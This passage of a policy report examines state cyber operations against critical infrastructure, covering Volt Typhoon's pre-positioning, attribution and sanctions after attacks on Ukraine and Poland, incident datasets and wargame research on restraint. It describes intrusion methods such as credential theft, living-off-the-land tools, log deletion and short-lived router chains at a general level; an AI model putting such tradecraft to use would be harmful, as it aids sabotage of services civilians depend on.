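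American agencies were more confident nine months later. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 warning from CISA (the American cyber defence agency), the FBI, the National Security Agency and allied governments, expresses high confidence that the group was preparing for disruption. The agencies had confirmed break-ins mainly in communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater. The hackers had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years, so the first break-ins happened in early 2019 or earlier, though Bamber and Shelley date the campaign only from mid-2021.

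The hackers usually began by studying an organisation's network and the people who ran it. They got in through a flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a firewall, and looked for an administrator's password. With that they could reach the server that holds every employee's account details and copy its database. They probably cracked the passwords elsewhere, and could then log in as staff.

Once inside, they used tools that come with Windows and rarely installed malicious software, so their activity looked like routine administration. Security specialists call this technique "living off the land". In some cases they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside office hours, when a login might have set off an alarm. They also deleted selected log entries.

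CISA and its partners had several reasons to suspect planned sabotage. The choice of victims did not fit ordinary spying, and some victims were small organisations that mattered because they served larger ones or important places. After stealing passwords, the hackers explored the network but did little else except return to keep their passwords current. At one victim, they probably did this by copying the account database from three servers over four years. They also looked for ways into operational technology, sometimes by trying the equipment makers' default passwords. In one confirmed case, they reached a control system and could have moved to a second.

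This evidence is strong but circumstantial. The intruders took almost nothing except passwords for years, which would have yielded little intelligence, so preparation for an attack is the better explanation. But investigators inferred that purpose from the intruders' behaviour, and most of the access they found was in office networks, at least one step away from the control systems. Even Bamber and Shelley, who report that analysts judged the operation to be pre-positioning, call it an espionage campaign in the same sentence.

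### What China says

China denies any connection with Volt Typhoon and accuses the United States of inventing the story. In April 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company 360 published a report that called the affair a "conspiratorial swindling campaign" by American intelligence agencies, aimed at Congress and taxpayers, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to immediately stop cyberattacks against China* (2024). The foreign ministry also demanded that the United States stop cyberattacks on China.

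China has made specific charges too. In April 2025 police in Harbin accused three American agents of cyberattacks during that year's Asian Winter Games. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on China Issuing Warrants for U.S. Agents* (2025), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the US government had attacked the Games' information system and critical infrastructure in the surrounding province.

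The claim that Volt Typhoon is an invention is hard to believe, because private companies have found and described the group's activity themselves, though the best known of these companies are American. The counter-charge that the United States has broken into Chinese infrastructure could well be true, but that would not weaken the evidence about Volt Typhoon.

### The Geneva meeting

Officials from the outgoing Biden administration met Chinese officials in Geneva in December 2024. The following April, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Chinese officials had all but admitted responsibility.

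Heise's *Volt Typhoon*, a German summary of the *Journal*'s report, says the Americans had explained how dangerous the intrusions were and warned that they could be seen as an act of war. They also raised the possibility that China's leaders did not know the full extent of the operation. A Chinese official's reply was "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", according to a former American official quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (2025). Most of the American delegation took it as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* reports that they concluded China wanted to scare the United States out of joining a war over the island.

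China rejected the story the next day. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025), spokesperson Lin Jian calls the story "complete disinformation" and says that China had itself complained to the United States about attacks on Chinese critical infrastructure.

All public accounts of the meeting rely on one newspaper's unnamed sources, and the detailed impressions come from the American side. The admission is therefore plausible but unproven. If it happened, it supplied a motive that engineers could not have found by examining a hacked server.

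### Still there in 2026

Volt Typhoon used to hide its traffic by sending it through hijacked home and small-office routers. The FBI disrupted one large network of these routers, the KV Botnet, in early 2024. The group then relied more on a method it had been using since late 2023, which researchers at the American telecoms company Lumen call Silent Train. The hackers link a few hijacked devices into a chain, use it for about four hours on average and then take it apart (Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*). They can build a new chain in under two minutes, so there is no fixed network for the police to seize.

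Lumen has notified hundreds of victims, including organisations in water, energy, rail, aviation and the emergency services, and says its count is incomplete. Energy Department facilities and utilities were also affected, according to sources cited in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Other states do it too

Almost any planned attack on a control system requires hidden access beforehand. The attackers in Ukraine and Poland had to get in before they could open breakers or ruin controllers.

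The same reasoning applies to the United States. If American software helped black out Caracas, American operators had almost certainly entered the Venezuelan grid before the night of the raid. Stuxnet, which journalists also linked to the United States, recorded normal readings inside the Iranian enrichment plant before damaging the centrifuges. The public knows more about Chinese access partly because American agencies and companies have published what they found.

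### The case that dormant access is allowed

The wording of norm F favours the intruder. Eastmere's government could argue that the hidden program on the company's computers is damage. That argument is harder to make about Volt Typhoon, because a hacker who logs in with a real password and uses Windows' own tools may leave no program behind. Deleting log entries alters the victim's records, but it doesn't interrupt the water supply.

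The intruder can also argue that peacetime spying is lawful, and the United States takes a similar view of its own spying. Another Chinese campaign, Salt Typhoon, broke into American telecoms companies and exposed the calls and text messages of senior officials. SecurityWeek reports that the US government regards this as similar to its own espionage but considers Volt Typhoon an unacceptable provocation. Telecommunications are also critical infrastructure, so the American objection must depend on what the intruder intends to do later, not on hidden access alone, and norm F has no test for this.

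A government could also defend its access as ordinary military planning. Armies prepare in peacetime to strike foreign ports and power stations, and some of these, such as a port on Guam that was loading warships, would be lawful targets in a war. If the fear of disruption kept the United States out of a war over Taiwan, China could argue that its access had saved lives.

This defence is weak because deterrence works only if the other side knows about the threat, and China denies having the access. A hint in a closed meeting followed by a public denial gives the United States very little information about what would trigger an attack.

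Making the threat openly would create a legal problem. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that declaring a readiness to use force is unlawful if using that force would be. Telling the United States that its water systems would fail if it helped Taiwan might therefore violate the UN Charter, or the ban on intervention if the failure did not amount to a use of force, but it still would not breach norm F.

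### The case that it is a breach

Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, accused the hackers of "pre-positioning to cause real-world harm to American citizens and communities" in a conflict, The Record reported. The argument behind this view is that spies can collect other people's secrets from a telecoms company, but a water plant's controls contain settings such as pump speeds and chlorine levels. A foreign government has no obvious peaceful reason to spend years secretly keeping the ability to change them.

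Military planning is a poor excuse here as well. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which China has joined, forbids armies from disabling drinking water installations to deny civilians water. An army might lawfully attack a particular pumping station, such as one that served only a base, but that would not justify access to town waterworks in general.

Hidden access can also do harm before anyone uses it. Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap* that China's hacking gives it leverage in peacetime as well as a means of causing havoc in war. An intruder who explores old control equipment may crash it by accident. A government that discovers the access during a crisis may assume an attack is about to start, whatever the intruder intended.

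These are good reasons to want a norm against dormant access, but they do not show that norm F already prohibits it. A water plant that runs normally has suffered neither damage nor impairment. A victim state could better argue that the break-in violated its sovereignty, though that too is open to dispute.

A new norm could forbid states from entering the operational technology of civilian services. Investigators would then have to prove only where the intruder had been, which they can sometimes do, and not what the intruder was planning. But the norm would miss much of what Volt Typhoon did, because the hackers were mainly in office networks. Extending it to those networks would prohibit much ordinary spying, which the major powers are unlikely to give up.

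### Why has the UN not settled it?

The governments best able to hide in foreign infrastructure helped write norm F, and any of them can block a change to it because changes require consensus. In 2015, the UN experts noted that a number of states were developing ICT capabilities for military purposes, but did not ask them to stop. The dispute over dormant access is about the intention behind it, which the experts offered no way to judge.

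A state that wants secret access to foreign networks benefits from stockpiling vulnerabilities, which means finding security flaws and keeping them secret for future use. *Existing and potential threats* (Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe, 2026) says that delegations discussed stockpiling at length in later talks, in the first Open-ended Working Group, but that the agreed report toned the subject down or treated it as a technical matter.

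States could not agree to define their terms either. In the second working group, Cuba, Iran, Russia and Syria wanted a common glossary of cyber threats, while Australia, Britain, the European Union and the United States were more critical of the idea, according to Persi Paoli and colleagues. A glossary might have forced states to decide where spying ends and preparation for an attack begins. But Western governments had another reason for caution, because Russia has long used "information security" to cover political content as well as computer systems.

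The silence benefits any state with a capable intelligence service. China can keep its access and deny it, and the United States avoids a rule that would restrict its own operations. States without such services gain least, because they may be unable to detect intruders in their networks, let alone enter other states' networks themselves. In the second working group, some delegations, including India and Russia's close ally Belarus, complained that legal grey areas over state responsibility gave governments deniability.

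Leaving the question open is defensible. Nobody could verify a ban on hidden access, and if the major powers ignored it from the first day, they might discredit the clearer norm against causing damage. But without an answer, a government that finds a foreign intelligence service hiding in its water system's networks has no agreed norm that plainly covers the intrusion.

Pre-positioning has not become a priority in the Global Mechanism. UNIDIR lists ransomware, state proxies and commercial intrusion tools among the main threats that states raised at the July 2026 plenary, but not pre-positioning. Australia, which joined the 2024 warning about Volt Typhoon, co-leads the thematic group on threats to critical infrastructure with Egypt. Australia could raise pre-positioning when the groups first meet in December, but either China or the United States could block a recommendation.

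## What happens to a state that is caught?

No UN body can rule that a state has broken norm F, so any penalty has to come from the victim and its allies. They first have to work out which state was responsible and then decide whether to name it publicly.

### From evidence to accusation

Investigators start with the evidence attackers leave behind. After the attacks on Polish energy sites in December 2025, ESET compared the wiper with older programs. Like a wiper that ESET had already linked to Sandworm with high confidence, it skipped certain folders and treated small files differently from large ones. The attackers had also tried to spread it through a Windows feature that lets administrators change every computer on a network at once, as Sandworm often does. ESET knew of no group other than Sandworm that had recently wiped data in the European Union.

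Some evidence pointed away from Sandworm. In Poland, the group had usually spied quietly or disguised its sabotage as ransomware, but this attack was open. ESET had not seen how the attackers got in, and said another group might have broken in first and then given Sandworm access, as happened in Ukraine in 2025. In that case, CERT Polska could also be right to link the servers and routers used in the attack to a different group, Static Tundra.

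Such clues can mislead. One server in the Polish case belonged to a children's programming school in Vladivostok, which the attackers had probably hijacked, so its Russian address proved little. Techniques are weak evidence too. CERT Polska found that a script used to launch the wiper shared a technique with Sandworm's scripts but no code. If attackers let language models write more of their code, it may contain fewer of the personal quirks that investigators look for.

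Even a good match identifies only a group, meaning a pattern of activity that researchers have named. Linking the group to a government office takes other evidence. Static Tundra and Dragonfly are two of several names for the same hackers. In March 2022 American prosecutors unsealed charges against three alleged members of Dragonfly, whom they identified as officers of the FSB's Centre 16. Governments could build on that work when they blamed Centre 16 for the Polish attack.

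When a government relies on secret intelligence, it may publish only its conclusion and how sure it is. In the UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls it "almost certain" that Russia attacked the satellite company Viasat, but the "new UK and US intelligence" behind this stays secret. The centre had rated North Korea's role in WannaCry "highly likely", according to the UK government's *Foreign Office Minister condemns North Korean actor for WannaCry attacks*. On the scale British assessors now use, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90% and "almost certain" means at least 95%.

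Ministers then decide whether to accuse the state publicly. In March 2022 Anne Neuberger of the White House warned of possible Russian attacks on satellite networks but did not blame Russia for the attack on Viasat, according to Nextgov's *US and Allies Attribute Attack on U.S. Satellite Provider in Ukraine* (2022). Two months later the United States and its allies did blame Russia. A government may hold back because an accusation creates pressure to respond, or because it wants its allies to make the accusation at the same time. The EU can make a formal accusation only if all 27 members agree.

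### How long does an accusation take?

Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network supplied internet connections to Ukraine's armed forces and to customers across Europe. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, attackers sent commands that overwrote the memory of customers' modems, disabling tens of thousands of them. The Ukrainian military was probably the main target, but the German manufacturer Enercon also lost remote control of 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts (Reuters, *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines*, 2022). The turbines kept running on autopilot, but engineers could not reset them remotely (Niranjan, *War highlights energy systems vulnerability*, 2022). Enercon had reconnected more than 95% of them by 19 April (Evwind, *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*).

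The table gives the time between five attacks and a formal accusation by the United States, Britain or the EU.

| Attack | Date | Formal accusation | Delay | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid | 23 December 2015 | 19 October 2020, by the United States | 4 years 10 months | Indictment of six Russian officers |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 19 December 2017, by Britain and the United States | 7 months | Statements; US indictment and sanctions in 2018 |
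| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018, by Britain and the United States | 7½ months | Statements; US sanctions a month later; the 2020 indictment |
| Viasat | 24 February 2022 | 10 May 2022, by the EU, Britain, the United States and others | 2½ months | Statements |
| Polish energy sites | 29 December 2025 | 13 July 2026, by the EU and Britain | 6½ months | Statements and sanctions |

The date given for the Ukrainian grid is the day the US Justice Department announced the charges, as RFE/RL reported. A grand jury had approved them four days earlier. The EU had already sanctioned the officers' unit in July 2020, partly over the same blackouts.

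Victims often blame a state publicly much sooner than their allies do. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia soon after the 2015 blackout. Polish ministers had blamed Russia by 14 January 2026, about two weeks after the attack on Poland's energy grid, according to The Moscow Times' *Poland Accuses Russia of Launching Major Cyberattack on Energy Grid* (2026).

Delays in accusing states have not shrunk steadily, as they might have if technical skill were the only limit. The quickest accusation followed the Viasat attack, when Western governments were already punishing Russia for the invasion and had little to lose by accusing it. In the Polish case, CERT Polska published its technical findings after a month, and the formal accusation came five and a half months later. Governments may have spent some of that time gathering intelligence, but they also had to agree on wording and prepare sanctions.

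States can take even longer to publicly attribute spying. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) accuses Centre 16 of targeting defence ministry email accounts since 2017 and the network of France's Moscow embassy in 2018.

A long delay before any penalty gives the attacker time to strike again. American prosecutors brought charges over the Ukrainian blackouts in 2020. By then, they said, the unit responsible had gone on to release NotPetya and disrupt the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

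### What can the victim do?

The mildest response is a public statement. France also decided to summon the Russian envoy in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Paris to summon Russia envoy over vast cyber campaign* (2026).

An indictment requires more, because prosecutors have to persuade a grand jury and be ready to prove the case in court. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) lists what each man allegedly did. Three are accused of writing parts of both NotPetya and the malware used against either the Olympics or the Ukrainian grid. Ukraine, Georgia, South Korea, New Zealand and Britain helped the investigators, as did Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter. The damage to Heritage Valley's hospitals gave the prosecutors in Pittsburgh a local victim. But Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, so the officers will face a court only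 if they travel to a country willing to hand them over.

Sanctions usually freeze a person's assets and ban that person from travelling to the countries that impose them. In July 2026 the EU and Britain announced their first joint package of cyber sanctions. The EU listed nine people and four organisations, and Britain listed 24 people and organisations. OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* reports that the EU did not list Centre 16 itself. The UK government named leaders of the GRU, a different agency, along with the people behind a password-stealing program and a pro-Kremlin media company. The package therefore punished Russia's wider conduct more than the attack on Poland.

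Governments can also expel diplomats. The United States expelled ten Russian officials in April 2021 over several complaints, including a large cyber-espionage campaign. Russia then expelled ten Americans.

The riskiest option is to retaliate with a cyber operation. In June 2019 *The New York Times* reported that the United States had placed malware inside Russia's power grid, partly as a warning. President Trump denied it. If the report was right, the United States responded to Russian intrusions by pre-positioning malware of its own.

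In 2021 guidance published by the UN General Assembly, UN experts said that a victim's response must respect the UN Charter and other international law. The law lets a victim take countermeasures, meaning acts that would otherwise be unlawful, but only against the state responsible. A government that attacks the wrong country's network breaks the law, even if it does so by mistake.

### What rules do the accusers cite?

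In nine official texts, accusers say that an attack broke the UN norms, that it broke international law, or simply that it was reckless.

| Accuser and subject | UN norms | International law |
|---|---|---|
| United States, indictment of 2020 | No | No; charges under US criminal law |
| EU, Viasat | Yes | Calls the invasion illegal, but not the cyberattack |
| United States, Viasat | No | Calls the invasion illegal, but not the cyberattack |
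| Britain, Viasat | No | No |
| Germany, Viasat | No | No |
| EU, July 2026 | Yes | Yes, in a general appeal to all states |
| Poland, July 2026 | Yes | Yes; accuses Russia of violating it |
| France, July 2026 | Yes | Only as a limit on France's own response |
| Britain, July 2026 | No | No |

In its Viasat declaration, reproduced in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022), the EU said Russia's behaviour was contrary to expectations set by all UN members, "including the Russian Federation". France likewise reminded Russia in 2026 that it had endorsed the UN framework. The norms are useful here because an accuser can hold Russia to a standard that Russia accepted.

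Other governments chose vaguer language on the same day in May 2022. In *Attribution of Russia's Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine*, US Secretary of State Blinken (2022) appealed to the "rules-based international order" without naming a rule. The German Foreign Office's *Statement by a Foreign Office Spokesperson on the cyber attack* (2022) describes how the attack disrupted maintenance of German wind turbines and calls such attacks unacceptable. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on Russia's malicious cyber activity affecting Europe and Ukraine* (2022) comes closer to the terms of norm F by describing the satellite service as critical infrastructure.

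None of the nine texts cites norm F specifically, even though sabotage of a heating plant is close to what its drafters had in mind. One reason may be that an accuser would have to say which law the attacker broke, and only 37 states have published their views on how international law applies in cyberspace (Khotcholava, 2026, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*).

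The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) is the clearest of the nine because it accuses Russia of violating both international law and the norms. However, it does not specify which ones. France applied the UN framework to a long campaign that was mainly spying, which norm F does not prohibit. Applying the norms this loosely keeps them in public view, but lets Russia reply that France is complaining about something every large state does.

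### Is being named a punishment?

Governments that name attackers think naming them helps. *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), presents exposure and sanctions as parts of the same response. In an accompanying statement, the EU promises to impose consequences on those responsible.

Accusations have become more common and better supported. The Viasat hack was the first cyberattack that the EU attributed to the Russian state, according to Agence Europe's *EU condemns Russian attack on Ukrainian satellites on 24 February* (2022). In July 2025, NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2025) listed six allies that had recently traced attacks to the GRU or to hackers it sponsored. In 2026, France published a technical report with its accusation, so outside experts could check part of the case.

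Russia's answer to such accusations has hardly changed. Its London embassy said in 2018 that the NotPetya accusation was "not backed by any evidence", according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office's accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018). In July 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said of such accusations that "we never hear any evidence", according to AFP's *Russia slams 'baseless' EU accusations of cyber attacks* (2026). He said this the day after France published its technical report and more than five months after CERT Polska published its own. He added that Russia had learned to get round sanctions and that they would not change its policy.

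China makes the objection more carefully. In July 2021 the United States, the EU and others blamed hackers based in China for breaking into Microsoft email servers around the world. China's foreign ministry replied that the technical details the United States had released did not form a complete chain of evidence.

The objection has some merit. The UN experts asked for accusations to rest on substantiated facts, and a country without a strong intelligence service cannot judge a claim whose evidence stays secret. Officials also get details wrong. A Polish minister said the country had come "very close to a blackout", which CERT Polska's findings do not support. However, the experts did not say the facts must be public, and Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that the law does not require states to publish them. A rule requiring full publication would favour the attacker, who could deny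 any accusation that depended on a secret source. A reasonable compromise would be for the accusing state to publish its technical evidence and say which conclusions rest on intelligence, so that other countries could at least see how much they are taking on trust.

The better test of whether shaming works is how the accused states behaved afterwards, and the results are poor. Sandworm attacked Ukraine's grid twice in 2022, after the United States had charged six of its alleged members. In 2025 ESET investigated more than ten destructive attacks that it attributed to the group. The condemnation of WannaCry does not seem to have deterred North Korea either. In July 2024 American prosecutors charged a man they described as a North Korean military hacker with ransomware attacks on American hospitals. The European Union (2025) said that malicious activity linked to China had increased in recent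 years, although in 2021 it had urged the Chinese authorities to act.

The best example of a state changing its behaviour after being caught concerns trade secrets, not infrastructure. The United States indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014 for stealing from American companies, and by September 2015 it was preparing sanctions. That month President Xi agreed that neither country would conduct or knowingly support such theft. The security company FireEye later reported a sharp fall in break-ins by Chinese groups. But the fall had begun before the agreement, while China was reorganising its armed forces, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The threat of sanctions probably mattered more than embarrassment. Similarly, Russia arrested members of the ransomware group REvil only after Biden had pressed Putin directly.

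Governments are also less likely to accuse their allies. No Western government has formally blamed the United States or Israel for Stuxnet, which did more physical damage than the attack on Poland. Documents leaked in 2013 linked a break-in at Belgium's main telecoms company to British intelligence, but Belgium and the EU imposed no sanctions on Britain. This selective naming makes it easier for Russia and China to present the norms as a weapon that Western governments use against their rivals, although it does not make the accusations against Russia false.

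Meyer (2026), a former Canadian diplomat who advises the Swiss organisation ICT4Peace, suggests that states review one another's conduct at the UN, using the same procedure for every country, as they already do for human rights. A government would probably leave its secret operations out of its own account, but other states, including its allies, could question it about them in public.

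## Have the norms restrained anyone?

Governments accused of breaking norm F have faced few consequences, yet the disasters many experts once predicted have not happened. No public evidence confirms that the United States, China or Russia has ever used software in peacetime to wreck another's power grid or water supply. The norm might explain this, but there are at least four other explanations.

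| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The norm works | States hold back even when an attack would be useful and safe, they do so more after 2015, and weak countries benefit as well as strong ones |
| States fear retaliation | Attackers spare countries that can hit back and choose victims that cannot |
| The tools disappoint | States attack, but the effects are small, brief or out of control, and those who want real damage use missiles |
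| Rivals have settled tacit limits | A lot of activity stops just short of a level that both sides recognise, whatever the UN text says |
| Breaches stay hidden | Old cases keep coming to light, mostly small ones that looked like accidents |

More than one of these can be true, and the answer may differ for a war in Ukraine and a standoff between the United States and China.

### Counting incidents

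The second version of the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset lists 433 operations between pairs of rival states from 2000 to 2020. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, written by the dataset's compilers, classifies 61% of them as espionage, 28% as simple disruptions, and 10.7%, or about 46 incidents, as doing more serious harm to the target's systems. On the compilers' severity scale, which runs from one (probing a network) to ten (mass death), few incidents reached five or six and none went higher.

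This low ceiling is the best statistical evidence that states either hold back or fail when they try. But the dataset leaves out criminal gangs, so most attacks on hospitals are missing, and it stops before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It also counts each operation once, however many attacks it included. American government staff contributed to the project, and the compilers admit they cannot remove the resulting bias.

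The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), led by Heidelberg University, covers attacks by criminals and activists as well as states. Its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* contains 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024, all taken from public sources. Its codebook (EuRepoC, 2023) counts a foiled attack only if the intruders got into the network, and defines critical infrastructure broadly, including the defence industry, research and digital service providers.

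EuRepoC's coders measure intensity by giving up to two points each for data theft, disruption, control of a system, the reach of any physical effects, and the duration of those effects. They multiply the total by 1.5 if an attack causes widespread disruption to a service that society depends on. The five-hour blackout in the Eastmere example would get about five points before any multiplication. The dormant implant in the city's breaker controls would get one, although whoever planted it could black out the city at will.

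Another rule excludes disruption caused by a victim's own precautions. The halt in fuel deliveries at Colonial Pipeline would therefore not count toward that attack's score, because the company closed the pipeline itself.

Using EuRepoC's data, *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) counts 87 attacks on critical infrastructure in the European Union in 2025, down from 115 the year before. Transport was the most frequent target, with 18 incidents, followed by health with 15.

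The figures mix state operations with ordinary crime, so the drop is not evidence that norm F is working. Attackers also reached more victims with fewer operations, often by breaking into a shared supplier. Across all sectors, operations against EU targets fell from 211 to 179, while the number of targets rose from 357 to 388. Among operations attributed to Russian actors, the share with a disruptive element rose from 55% to over 69%.

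The EU count excludes one of the most serious incidents of the year because it happened in Norway, which is not a member. In April 2025 a pro-Russian group called Z-Pentest fully opened a valve at a dam in the west of the country, and water poured out for hours before anyone noticed. Nobody was hurt. According to an advisory by the United States and its partners, the group's founders had left another hacking group because they were unhappy with how much money Russian military intelligence gave it.

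Neither dataset counts breaches of norm F, because that would require establishing attribution, intent and legality for each incident. EuRepoC does code state responsibility and possible breaches of law, but its coders can only use what investigators and governments have published.

### Could there be many hidden breaches?

Both datasets miss operations that nobody discloses. Riedel and Runge (2025), who assessed whether such data could help forecast conflict, warn that operations against infrastructure are hard to detect and often escape conflict monitoring. Victims who discover an intrusion may also not report it. According to Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma*, a study of Russian operations in Ukraine, the Ukrainian power companies discovered the intruders months before the blackout of December 2015, but none of them reported the intrusion or acted on it.

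A low count of cyber operations can reflect either restraint or good concealment, and the data don't show which. For example, only four of the 34 operations attributed to China in 2025 targeted EU member states. Rottinger and colleagues think China may be showing restraint towards the EU, but they also think the true number of victims is much higher, partly because security companies often describe a campaign against thousands of organisations without naming any.

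Some small cases are probably missing from the record because the breaches were hidden, as the near miss at the smaller Polish heating plant suggests, but that cannot explain the absence of long blackouts in major cities.

Secrecy has hidden preparation for attacks much better than it has hidden damage. The *Threat Landscape Report 2025* from CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions, attributes 38% of the malicious activity it recorded that year to espionage and pre-positioning combined. Grouping them as one motive is sensible because they are hard to tell apart, but it leaves the share that was preparation for an attack unknown.

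### Do states fear retaliation?

Outsiders cannot see a government decide not to attack, so researchers have turned to wargames, in which people play a country's leaders in a crisis and explain their choices.

Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* examines six games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 American officials and experts. In five of them, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had already caused destruction. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch cyberattacks. Many said they feared a cyberattack could "lead to nuclear war".

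The players were just as reluctant to respond to cyberattacks. In all six games the other side carried out large attacks, and no American team retaliated for them, even though the organisers had told the players who was responsible. One player explained, "This is cyber—it's different psychologically."

If real governments behave like this, an attacker has less to fear than the theory of retaliation assumes. The players' restraint stayed the same even though the adversary changed from game to game, so Schneider concluded that it came from their own concerns rather than any particular enemy's threats. This restraint may be peculiar to Americans, who depend heavily on computers and have plenty of other weapons.

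Later games suggest the opposite. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a game with 580 players, about 71% of them American, in 115 teams. Each team governed an imaginary country in a dispute with an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour. Some teams received a secret way to disable the neighbour's nuclear command system, some learned that their own system could be disabled, and the rest had either both conditions or neither.

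In the milder of two crises, 30% of teams carried out cyberattacks on civilian targets and 40% on military ones. In the more severe crisis, 92% of the teams that had a cyberweapon and were vulnerable to the same attack used the weapon, compared with 82% of those that had only the weapon. The vulnerable teams were no more cautious, although fear of suffering the same attack should have restrained them. Many players in these games described cyberattacks as the less escalatory option because they were covert, whereas players in the earlier games had worried that such attacks would escalate the crisis.

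The results don't transfer directly to norm F, because a nuclear command system is not a public service. But they show that restraint in these games weakened when players had a tool they trusted. *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2022), an article on the same series of games, reported that cyber operations still had little influence on how violent the crises became. Teams used them mainly to shape the public story before fighting began and to support their armed forces afterwards.

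A game called Tantalus tested threats more directly. Players chose an action, heard the other players' threats, and could change their minds before acting, so the researchers could see which attacks a threat had prevented. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports that across 394 games with 1,090 players, threats stopped planned cyberattacks about as often as planned conventional ones. But players threatened retaliation far less often when they expected a cyberattack, apparently because they thought the attack was inevitable.

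The type of government may matter too. In crisis games described by The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, authoritarian governments escalated to cyber measures 35% of the time and democracies 18%. Crisis games are limited evidence, however, because their players don't face the consequences of a real war.

Survey experiments suggest which attacks would lead the public to press for retaliation. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021), Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed 2,028 people in several countries television reports of cyber or conventional terrorist attacks. Support for military retaliation depended on whether the attack killed anyone. Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave found in an experiment that Americans' preferred response varied with the harm done and with who had attacked, according to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022). Hedgecock and Sukin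 argue in *Responding to Uncertainty* that the most important factor is how soon and how certainly a government can name the attacker.

These experiments suggest that attackers are fairly safe from retaliation if they kill no one and are slow to trace. That fits the record well, though not perfectly. Russia's attackers cut off electricity in Ukraine, which had no alliance to defend it, but in Poland, a NATO member, they damaged equipment without causing an outage. Fear of retaliation may have influenced their choice of targets, or they may have failed to do more.

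### Do the tools disappoint?

Many planned attacks fail, and those that succeed often achieve little. Maschmeyer explains this with what he calls a trilemma. Hackers have to work in secret through systems that belong to someone else, and they want speed (a short time between starting and having an effect), intensity (severe effects or many victims), and control over both the system and the consequences. Improving one usually means giving up some of the others.

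An attacker in a hurry has little time to learn how a control room works and may overlook a backup, but spending two years learning it gives defenders more time to find the attacker. Software that spreads by itself reaches many victims quickly, but its makers can no longer choose which victims it reaches.

Maschmeyer tested the idea on five operations that investigators attribute to groups sponsored by Russia.

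| Operation in Ukraine | Preparation | Result | Effect on the balance of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Staff restored the computers from backups within 20 hours | Negligible |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Power back within 6 hours | Negligible |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Power back within 75 minutes | Negligible |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Lasting destruction of data, with heavy damage outside Ukraine | Measurable |
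| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 victims, most of them in Russia; the encryption was reversible | Negligible |

The 2015 blackout, caused by a cyberattack, deprived Ukraine of about 0.015% of a day's electricity. NotPetya was the only cyberattack that did serious strategic harm, and its makers lost control of it.

The war that began in 2022 supports this explanation. *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that Russia never launched the all-out cyberwar that many people expected. Respect for infrastructure cannot be the reason, because Russia was bombing power stations at the time. It wanted to cut off the electricity, and mostly chose to do so with missiles. *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer 2022), a reply to a critic, adds that cyber operations become less attractive as a state's goals become more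 important and urgent, as they usually do in a war.

This theory is not enough to rely on alone, because it is based on only five operations by one country against another and leaves out operations that stayed secret. It also sets a high standard for success, a shift in the balance of power, when a government might be satisfied with frightening people or distracting an opponent.

More importantly, Maschmeyer's trilemma explains why attacks do little damage, but it doesn't explain why states would refrain from trying. He expects capable states to keep using cyber operations despite a high failure rate. In 2021 he observed that Sandworm had apparently given up disruptive attacks on Ukraine and returned to spying, but it attacked the Ukrainian grid twice in 2022.

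The limits may also loosen. Maschmeyer warned that simpler, standardised control equipment could make it easier to cause large-scale physical effects. The attack on Poland's wind and solar farms, which used similar devices, was an early sign of this. If power grids are protected mainly by attackers' poor tools, that protection will shrink as the tools improve.

### Have rivals settled on tacit limits?

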